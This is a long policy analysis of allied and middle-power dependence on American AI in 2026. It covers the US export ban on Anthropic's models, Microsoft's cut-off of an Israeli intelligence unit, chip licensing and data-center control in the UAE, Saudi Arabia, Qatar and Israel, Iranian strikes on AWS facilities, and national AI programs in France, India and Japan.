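Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, even though its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had been among the groups that spent thousands of hours probing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. One unnamed source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

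The order treated Britain, France and Japan, which all have defense pacts with Washington, the same as China and Russia. President Macron called it "strictly nationalist" in some regards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify afterward, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026) reports that the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral, and said that the country could not rely on the goodwill of partners.

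Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, linked the ban to defense most directly, saying it had implications for the armed forces because drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models. He did not say that any British unit had lost a system, and The Next Web's list of British users who lost service consists of hospitals, financial firms and government researchers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it, and users could fall back on Opus 4.8. A military that had built its planning or cyber defense around one model for a year would have been affected much more.

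The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France that week and discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, but published few details. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the European leaders met with Trump and the heads of AI companies but did not address the order or reach a conclusion.

The EU joined Pax Silica in late June after informal assurances that it would not have to copy US chip controls. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior official for digital policy, went to Washington to sign, and his first request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. He did not get even an informal one, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*.

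Reiners nevertheless thinks Europeans have overreacted. He argues that the order was a hasty response to a reported jailbreak and that officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He also argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would not start by making its most profitable companies turn away customers. The evidence supports his view of the motive. Nothing suggests that Washington was trying to change British or French policy in June, and the shutdown affected Americans as much as anyone.

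His argument about cost is weaker. The shutdown hurt Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and two weeks later Lutnick solved that problem with a list. Officials could deny a model to one government without checking users' nationality, because the company already knows which accounts belong to that government's ministries and armed forces. The supplier would lose one customer by closing those accounts. It could still lose sales elsewhere, and that threat might well restrain Washington in a trade dispute, but it would probably matter less if American officials believed the customer was about to start a war they opposed.

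In June 2026 the US government ended the use of a hosted model in every allied country within a day, and no ally could delay it. Britain was not the target, but the opposition test depends more on whether the US can cut off access than on why it does so. The episode therefore shows that Britain could not use such a model against American wishes.

### What suppliers have withheld since June

Denying access from the start attracts less attention than withdrawing it later. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. It did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model before release, although it let similar American organizations do so, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested every earlier Anthropic model for which the company ran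 such tests. Anthropic has not explained the decision, and British officials saw it as part of a wider protectionist turn among American developers. No US order is known to have required the decision.

OpenAI treated Britain better. It switched off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards against cyberattacks so the institute could test the model before its public release in September, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

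A government that tests a model learns what the model can do, which helps it prepare its defenses, but testing does not let its armed forces use the model in an operation. Britain may know more than any other ally about Astra's ability to attack networks and still be unable to launch an attack with it. It is unclear whether any allied military has the unrestricted version for its own use.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

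A supplier can also cut off a foreign military's access to its services without any government asking it to. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

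Microsoft based this decision on its own business records, without reading the unit's files. The records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. A supplier that promises not to look at a customer's data can therefore still learn enough from its own records to object to how the customer uses its services.

Among the cases here, this comes closest to a cut-off of an ally's AI in battle. Israel's army had begun a ground offensive in Gaza City nine days before Smith's announcement. But the unit had seven weeks' warning from the newspaper article. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data center within days of the article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept selling Israel other services, including cybersecurity, and an Israeli official said the army had lost no operational capability.

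The cut-off did little military harm because Israel had time to switch to another supplier. Amazon was free to take the business because only Microsoft had objected. An order from Washington could have bound both companies.

Neither this case nor the June order shows what would happen to an army that lost its main AI system without warning during an offensive. The June order affected no known military operation. Ukraine's loss of some Starshield service in October 2026 did affect fighting, but Starshield is a satellite link, not an AI system.

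### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has faced a supplier's conditions too. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to DW. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could severely limit its federal contracts. Chatham House reports that no American company had received it before. Secretary Pete Hegseth later wrote that his department had permanently expelled Anthropic.

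The break had been described as permanent, but Claude supported American operations in Iran during the dispute, and Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, to use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Trump said after the G7 meeting that he no longer considered the company a national security threat. In early July the label remained in place and Anthropic's lawsuit against it was still pending. Bove describes the relationship by then as an uneasy truce.

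The Pentagon had other domestic suppliers, as it did when Google left Project Maven. RUSI notes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed quiet during the dispute and pursued their own deals with the national security agencies. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, which gives those companies a financial reason not to impose limits like Anthropic's.

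The US government also has legal power over the company itself. The June order showed that the government could stop Anthropic's foreign sales and, because of how the company operates, its domestic sales too. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can require a company to accept and prioritize national defense contracts. Officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, according to press reports at the time, though lawyers disagree about whether it could force a developer to change what its model will do. As a last resort, the government could turn to American courts and police, which can reach most of the company's staff, machines and weights.

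A dependent state has none of this. Britain could stop buying from Anthropic, but that would be a smaller punishment than the Pentagon's and would leave Britain without the model. The EU can demand more, because its AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office request documents from developers and evaluate their models. In the spring, a spokesman said the Commission would use those powers, which took effect in August 2026, to get access to Mythos if necessary. The powers cover what a company sells in Europe but do not oblige it to keep selling there, and in June Anthropic could not have obeyed an order to keep selling without breaking American law.

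American power over suppliers has limits. As of early July, Anthropic had not publicly agreed to drop its two conditions despite months of pressure, and a company that objects can go to court. If the United States had had only one frontier developer, the Pentagon would have had to accept that firm's terms or try to override them by law in the middle of a war. A middle-sized state with a single national developer, as France has in Mistral, would be in a similar position. It could give its supplier legal orders that Britain could never give to Anthropic, but it would have no second domestic firm if the supplier refused or fell behind.

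## Data centers in the Gulf: who owns them, who runs them, who can stop them

A customer of a hosted model has no control over the machines that run it. The Gulf monarchies are trying to change that by putting the machines on their own territory. Since 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have negotiated with Washington for several hundred thousand American AI chips. How much independence the chips bring depends on who fills four roles that a phrase like "Qatar's chips" does not distinguish.

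The host state provides land and electricity, and it can send in the police. The owner has title to the chips. The operator employs the engineers, holds the passwords and encryption keys, and controls which customers' programs run. The license holder has US government permission to receive the chips, and can lose it. If a ministry owns and runs a data center on its own soil, it depends on the US government only for the license. If an American cloud company owns and runs a center with 200,000 chips, the local government is only the host and might be unable to run a program on any of them, even with its army a few miles away.

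### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The core of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The partners originally planned for G42 to build the cluster and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it.

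Recent plans in Saudi Arabia and Israel imply 2.25 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would power roughly 320,000 to 440,000 chips. Much of this is still only planned. Officials expected OpenAI to take a fifth of the campus, but the company had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

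Chips for the Emiratis themselves came slowly. The first American approvals, in October 2025, fell under an agreement that tied chip shipments to matching Emirati investment in the United States, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*. A month later, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

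A Blackwell chip has a little over twice the processing power of an H100, so G42's allowance was equal to at least 70,000 H100s. That is more than the 50,000 that the abandoned rule of January 2025 would have allowed all ordinary Emirati buyers over three years, but only about 4 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The National reported that the first shipments arrived in May 2026, after the UAE gave assurances that unauthorized parties would not get access. By July, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

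In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favored category that includes many of the closest US allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who may now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license.

| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed; no end date |
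| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed; no end date |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to stay approved. The Secretary of Commerce would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. If he refused, the companies would need a license for each new purchase. They would keep the chips they already had, because the approval covers only exports and transfers.

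BIS has not explained what becoming an American company involves. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have promised that American investors will own most of G42. But June Park, a political economist who spoke to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present status without restructuring. If G42 did become American, it could probably buy more chips, but Abu Dhabi would no longer control it. Washington could then give orders to G42 directly, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

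The approval given to the Emirati armed forces matters more for military independence, though it has attracted less attention. They can buy, own and run as many chips as Nvidia will sell them, and the April deadline does not apply to them. The approval does not cover contractors or state-owned companies, so the armed forces would need their own technicians or a BIS-approved contractor. General American bans on certain end uses still apply. There is no public report of the armed forces buying chips this way.

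The UAE owed its promotion partly to the war with Iran. BIS credits it with a key role in advancing American interests during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes the country's growing importance in Washington's strategy toward Tehran. If the UAE opposed a future American war, it could lose the access it gained. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, as the export control law allows, and could withdraw it in the same way.

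### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain, the Saudi equivalent of G42, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. It received the same approval in November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300s. On the day of the announcement, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States (The National, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025), so the license covered about 6 percent of the planned total.

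Humain has since announced a smaller project with Nvidia, for about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, with the main deployments due from mid-2027. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain in November 2025. At the same power per chip, it would hold roughly 160,000 to 220,000 chips. If his company xAI operates it, Saudi Arabia would gain a large site, but its government could direct few of the chips.

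Saudi Arabia's permission is also weaker than the UAE's. Park notes that Washington can revoke Humain's license for a particular product or user, while the UAE's status is part of the export regulations. She attributes the difference mainly to the UAE's closer defense ties and to the American export control officer stationed there, who may make it easier for Washington to judge Emirati compliance. Both countries have drawn criticism in Congress over their links to China.

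Qatar's agreement with the United States separates the roles more clearly than the other two. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate.

The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the larger group of chips as going to data centers that American companies own. Ownership would matter in a dispute. If a Qatari fund owned the building and the chips, and an American company only ran them, Qatar could end the contract and look for another operator. If the American company owned the building and the chips, Qatar would have to expropriate them.

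The agreement includes rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Neither government has said whether Qatar's armed forces may use QAI's chips. The Qatari state news agency's account gave no locations or timetable, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*.

### Israel

A week later Nvidia (2026) announced that four partners would install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. SDS AI plans 30,240 chips in 2027 and 100,000 by 2029 (Anews, *Nvidia, partners to deploy more than 200,000 AI chips in Israel*, 2026). Nebius, a Dutch-based cloud company, has contracted for more than 200 megawatts. The American company Crusoe plans tens of thousands of chips, and Highrise AI is working with Kardan, an Israeli infrastructure company.

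The project is commercial, and JNS's *NVIDIA to deploy more than 200,000 GPUs across Israeli AI data centers* found no reports of direct government participation. Israel's National AI Directorate wants 300,000 such chips in the country but has no budget or timetable for getting them. The state therefore only hosts the new centers, although its army is far stronger than those of the Gulf monarchies and already uses AI in war.

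Israel's army, satellites and intelligence services make it an independent military actor whoever owns these chips. The chips could add it to the smaller group of states that control their own frontier-scale AI, but only if the government could direct the private operators in wartime. It has some means to do so, since the companies will have staff and property subject to Israeli law, and Israel has many engineers who could take over from foreign personnel.

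### Chips controlled and chips hosted

The table separates chips that a government or its national AI company could own from those that other companies would run. Most of these chips are approved or planned, and few have arrived. The ranges for Stargate UAE and the xAI center are estimates based on their power supply.

| State | Could own | Would host for others |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 35,000 for G42 under the 2025 license; no numerical limit for G42 until April 2027, or for the armed forces | 320,000 to 440,000 at Stargate UAE, if completed |
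| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 for Humain | 160,000 to 220,000 with xAI, if completed and if xAI runs it |
| Qatar | 100,000 for QAI by the end of 2028 | 200,000 by the end of 2028 |
| Israel | None in the announced project | More than 200,000 by 2030 |

If G42, Humain or QAI ran downloaded weights on its own chips, its government would pass the consent and opposition tests, as Britain does with Trident. License conditions could still restrict how an army used the chips, but the usual penalty for a breach would be losing future deliveries, which a government in a serious war might accept.

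The host government fails the opposition test with chips at Stargate UAE or in the American-run centers in Qatar, because the operator can refuse to run the government's work. The UAE might therefore pass with a modest system of its own but fail with the much larger one next to it.

Humain's 35,000 chips are more than enough to run a strong open-weight model, so Saudi Arabia would probably pass the endurance test against a weaker neighbor, though not against a producer state.

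All four states fail the renewal test because none of them can manufacture advanced AI chips. Israel comes closest because it has many chip designers, including thousands of Nvidia employees. But its companies depend on foreign factories and are subject to the American limits of November 2026 on having their own designs made.

The tests also produce different results for different wars. Washington would have little reason to obstruct a Gulf state defending itself against Iran. But Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut off trade and travel with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and a similar dispute today would be between customers of the same American suppliers. Gupta warns that if two states at war depended on one cloud company, its board could become "a kind of high command," because no international rule requires the company to stay neutral. In such a war, the chips each state owned would matter much more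 than the chips it hosted.

### What a host would gain from seizing a data center

A host government could also try to seize the chips it hosts, and the threat of seizure might deter the company that owns them from closing an account. The 300,000 chips in the Qatari agreement are worth tens of billions of dollars, so an American company with most of them in Qatar would have a strong reason to avoid a quarrel. The host would find it much harder to deter the US government, which does not own the chips and could order the company to close the account anyway.

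If the threat failed and the host sent in soldiers, the operator could cancel the local staff's access from abroad, delete the encryption keys and shut down the servers, unless the soldiers cut the network connection first. What the host had left would depend on which parts of the system it captured.

- With the building and the chips alone, it would have working hardware. Its engineers could wipe the machines, install publicly available software and run an open-weight model. This might take weeks or months, and it would be harder if the operator had damaged the network or the cooling systems before leaving.
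- If it also had the operator's staff, it could restart the center sooner and keep it running longer. Foreign engineers would probably leave or refuse. The UAE is badly placed here, because only about 15 percent of its AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with over 90 percent in Israel, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites.
- To run the American company's own model, it would need the weights and the keys that decrypt them. An encrypted copy is useless without the keys. A host that wanted the weights would do better to steal them quietly, with the help of someone inside, than to seize the building and give the operator time to erase them.

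An open seizure would therefore give the host more computing power but probably not a better model. Qatar could triple the chips under its government's control, from 100,000 to 300,000. That would be a large gain against another Gulf state, but Qatar could do this only once, because Nvidia would then send no more chips or parts.

Saudi Arabia took over the American-owned oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and the wells kept producing for decades. A seized data center, by contrast, would lose most of its military value against a leading power within a few years.

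A Gulf government that seized a data center would also expose its own property to American retaliation. BIS values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Core42 is expanding a data center in New York and has leased space in Minneapolis, and MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Washington could freeze all these assets. The Gulf states also depend on American forces for much of their defense against Iran. Seizure would make sense only for a government that had already lost American supplies and protection, or expected to lose them anyway.

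### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

An Iranian attack can stop a Gulf data center faster than American licensing can. According to *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026), a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE on 1 March 2026, and another explosion damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks, which followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

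AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power failure should affect only one. Customers who keep copies in two zones can normally survive the loss of either. The attacks damaged several zones in the same region, so this protection failed. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's facilities there again in July.

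On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved or restored their data elsewhere. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that the outages had disrupted some banking in March. AWS was still repairing the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

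Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit Amazon's data center in Bahrain because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the ..." according to EnterpriseAM. Nobody has independently confirmed this. If it is true, Amazon and its American military customer decided to use the center that way, and Bahrain's government had no part in the decision, though the damage was on its territory. At the end of March, Iran named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, so hosting any of them now brings some risk.

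Iran also attacked American military bases in Bahrain and the UAE, so both states would probably have come under fire even without data centers. The centers gave Iran more targets and the hosts more to lose. Hosting raises the chance that a state will be drawn into someone else's war, but it does not increase the number of states that can use AI to start one, because the host does not control the system.

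A state that ran its own data center would not depend on an American operator, but the center would be no safer from missiles. Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, told EnterpriseAM that a cloud company can move work to its sites in other countries when one is hit, while a government running its own system may have nowhere to move it. A small state that relies on a single national data center to pass the opposition test can therefore find it harder to pass the endurance test.

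One proposed answer is a digital embassy, a set of servers abroad that stays under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet, and a backup abroad would depend on the country hosting it. The UAE is also considering spreading out its AI campus and building parts of it underground.

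The war has made building in the Gulf more expensive. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computers, and yearly war insurance of 0.5 percent of the investment would push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. Gulf governments may build anyway for strategic reasons, but American companies that decide based on profit may put fewer chips there.

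### Growing autonomy or dependence by design

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, also a director at the consultancy McLarty Associates, is the clearest advocate of the view that the Gulf is gaining autonomy. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), he describes the chip approvals as part of an American "Compute Diplomacy." He told EnterpriseAM that the region is making itself integral to America's computing network, and that open-source models, abundant energy and patient investment will give it "growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep."

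Soliman also ties computing power directly to defense. He said at a discussion reported by The National that Ukraine would have lost its war with Russia without AI. But it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of weapons, money and soldiers. Ukraine is also an awkward example of autonomy, given its trouble with Starshield.

Critics of the July rule agree with Soliman that the UAE has gained a lot. Just Security calls the change a remarkable victory for the UAE and argues that Washington gave up control over computing power, including conditions that had limited Chinese access to Emirati data centers, for little in return. The November rule has since restored limits on serving Chinese customers, but not the earlier conditions on what the UAE does with its own chips.

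Gupta argues that arrangements of this kind leave middle powers dependent, to varying degrees, on foreign chips, models and cloud services, whichever supplier they choose. Park's warning that Saudi Arabia's access "may be ephemeral" and the UAE's deadline both fit this reading. Eric Leandri, who runs the Abu Dhabi company Aleria, thinks this dependence is acceptable. He told The National that the Gulf "does not need to recreate the entire global technology ecosystem independently."

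The disagreement is partly about how long the UAE's autonomy would last. Each chip the UAE owns outright adds to its freedom of action, so it is more autonomous than it was in 2024, but it would lose much of that gain within a few years if suppliers cut it off. To achieve the lasting autonomy that Soliman forecasts, the Gulf would need a second source of advanced chips, which it does not have.

American politics could shift the balance either way. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some have asked whether a $500 million Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the chip approvals. Soliman doubts that the new Congress would reverse the policy, because American cloud companies now have their own interests in the Gulf.

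On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. Three days later, his administration approved 200,000 chips for American-run centers in Qatar. If such a tax drove American operators away, Gulf companies might take over more of the sites and own more of the chips in them, but they would still need Washington's permission to buy those chips.

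## National programs in France, India, Japan and other states

France, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada have engineers who could train a large model, while the Gulf monarchies have money and electricity but few such engineers. These six governments pay for some mix of domestic models, public computing centers and, in Japan, a chip factory. The United States could act against their domestic developers only indirectly, mostly by withholding chips.

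None of these states has a frontier model. American and Chinese companies developed virtually all the models that led LMArena, a ranking based on users' blind votes, in July 2026, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that every model a national program has trained from scratch is far behind the leaders. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the weights of a model), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Size is a crude measure of capability, since a small recent model can beat a large old one, but a forty-fold difference probably still reflects a real gap.

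### France

When European governments talk about an alternative to American AI, most have in mind Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. Its models trail those of its American and Chinese competitors, according to KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères*. The French state owns a share of Mistral through its investment bank, Bpifrance. In June 2026, the government gave two million civil servants an assistant developed with the company.

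The French armed forces' AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first protocol with Mistral in March 2025, the Ministère des Armées announced at the time. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. It covers the armed services and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The ministry has not disclosed the contract's value. Mistral's software will run on France's own infrastructure, according to Marchandon's Reuters report, *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). A model already installed there should therefore keep working even if Mistral went bankrupt or a foreign company bought it.

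Much of the present use is office work. The ministry's assistant, GenIAI, translates and summarizes documents on a secure internal network and has more than 100,000 users, according to RSIS's *France’s Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a Singaporean commentary. The ministry also uses Mistral's technology to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and control Pendragon, an experimental robot unit, according to an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director in Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026). AMIAD wants Pendragon's robots, which a shared AI system coordinates, in the army by 2027, according to Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense*. Mistral (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems, meaning software that runs inside equipment, among its research projects with the ministry. These would matter more in a war than document summaries,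 but they are still research.

The most secret work runs on Asgard, a supercomputer at the fortress of Mont-Valérien, just west of Paris. It has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearances maintain it, according to the Ministère des Armées. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes its purpose as training and running models on data that cannot leave a classified network, such as recordings of radar signals and underwater sound. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French firm Orange built Asgard with Nvidia chips. Since September 2025, France has had both a disconnected military AI system and a domestic model available to run on it, a combination no other state in this section is publicly known to have.

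On 19 June 2026, a week after the US order against Anthropic's models, France's defense minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an essential security interest, on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography (Ministère des Armées, *Intelligence artificielle : L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). EU law allows exceptions to ordinary public tendering for such interests, so the ministry can buy AI from trusted suppliers in weeks instead of months. The same text says that the ministry must control "the dependencies to which it consents." French doctrine thus accepts some foreign supply, including American chips, as long as the ministry has chosen it knowingly.

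France's spending on defense AI is modest, and published figures conflict. Army Recognition reports €130 million for 2024 and a plan to double that by 2030, when the military spending law ends. RSIS reports $150 million and says doubling it would reach $2.3 billion, but twice $150 million is only $300 million a year. The $2.3 billion may be a total for the whole period, although steady growth from €130 million to €260 million over seven years would add up to only about €1.4 billion.

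France has little civilian computing capacity but has large plans to expand it. Its three national research centers have a combined 237 petaflops, according to GENCI, which runs the country's public supercomputing. That figure counts 64-bit operations. One H100 can perform about 67 trillion of these per second, so the total matches the peak of about 3,500 H100s. The next public machine, Alice Recoque, will cost €554 million over five years of operation, according to France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). Its accelerators will come from the American company AMD.

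In March 2026 Mistral announced a first site south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. It aims for about 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Mistral AI заручилась 5 крупными клиентами до строительства инфраструктуры* (2026). At the power per chip of recent projects in the Middle East, 200 megawatts would supply about 65,000 to 89,000 chips. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, and Microsoft has promised to rent part of its computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). An American company would then rent from a French operator, the reverse of the usual arrangement, though the chips would still be American.

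Gulf investors are funding some of this expansion. A Saudi state fund owns shares in Mistral, and the company is developing a data center project in France with Abu Dhabi's MGX, according to ABC Color's *La francesa Mistral firma un contrato millonario para desarrollar la IA* (2026). The partners, who include Bpifrance and Nvidia, plan a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris, and expect to open its first part in 2028. If relations between Abu Dhabi and Paris broke down, MGX might stop paying, but France would still have the site, the staff and the police. French law also lets the government requisition private property when national security is at serious risk. Foreign ownership of chips on its soil is therefore a smaller problem for France than for the Emirates, because France would have local engineers to run them.

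### India

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. Its largest part is a pool of subsidized AI chips. Private Indian cloud companies buy the chips and quote an hourly price. The government pays up to 40 percent of that price, and approved startups, universities and public bodies pay the rest, on average about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The government counted roughly 38,000 chips in the pool by the end of 2025 and announced 20,000 more in February 2026. The 38,000 include several types of chip, and some were committed by providers but not yet running. Even if all of them were H100s, they would be about 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the same time.

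Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, writes that the Indian government increasingly decides who in the country gets computing power and on what terms. The government's IndiaAI Mission also funds a national data platform, AIKosha, and two model developers, the startup Sarvam and BharatGen, a university consortium led by IIT Bombay. But American chips and software tools remain central to the system. Chavez, who once ran policy work at Google and now works with CNAS, calls this a hybrid posture, in which India builds what it can control and keeps buying the rest. He also points out that the White House has not promised any partner that its access to the most advanced American AI will continue regardless of later decisions on export licenses.

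Both developers presented new models at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, about a twenty-seventh of Kimi K3's total, and BharatGen's Param2 has 17 billion. The government gave Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, which sets an upper limit on the computation it could have used. Running continuously at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the chips would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations (4,096 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds). That is about a quarter of 10²⁶, which the largest American models had passed by 2025, and Sarvam split its computing time among several models.

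India's subsidized pool serves mainly civilians. The armed forces have a separate Defence AI Project Agency, created in 2019. It has around 1 billion rupees a year for military projects, less than a tenth of what France spends on defense AI. India has still used AI in combat. After the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, Indian officers said the army had relied on domestic software to combine intelligence from many sources. Such software does not need a frontier model, so losing access to one would have changed little in those four days.

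In the 1980s, India wanted a powerful Cray X-MP/24 supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials refused to allow the sale because they feared that India would use the machine for nuclear weapons research or that the Soviet Union would gain access to it. They then allowed the sale of a smaller model, the X-MP/14, with conditions on who could use it and for what, and it went into service in Delhi in 1989. Supporters of the policy often cite the refusal as the reason India built its own supercomputer, but their account usually leaves out the smaller Cray.

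India did replace the system it could not buy, in about three years, but it used foreign parts that Washington had not blocked. The government founded a computing center, C-DAC, in 1988, and in 1991 the center finished the PARAM 8000, which linked many small processors to work in parallel. The processors were transputers from the British company Inmos. India would find few such sources of AI chips in 2026, because almost all suppliers of advanced chips are American or use American technology. Chinese companies are the exception, and India has fought China on their common border. This history supports the Indian argument that a supplier may refuse at an awkward moment, but it is weaker evidence that India could again build a substitute.

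### Japan

Japan spends more than France or India. CNAS finds that Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the public money that governments outside the United States and China have disclosed for sovereign AI. Most of Japan's large sums are for industry, and the biggest recipient is Rapidus, a company that eight Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make cutting-edge chips in Hokkaido.

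The Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, more than $11 billion, to Rapidus by 2025. In April 2026 it added about $4 billion, according to a Reuters report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Rapidus showed its first working transistors of the new generation in July 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. If it succeeds, Japan will be one of very few places where a company can make chips that advanced. The Japanese firm Preferred Networks designs AI accelerators and has agreed to work with Rapidus, so an AI chip designed and made in Japan is at least conceivable by the end of the decade.

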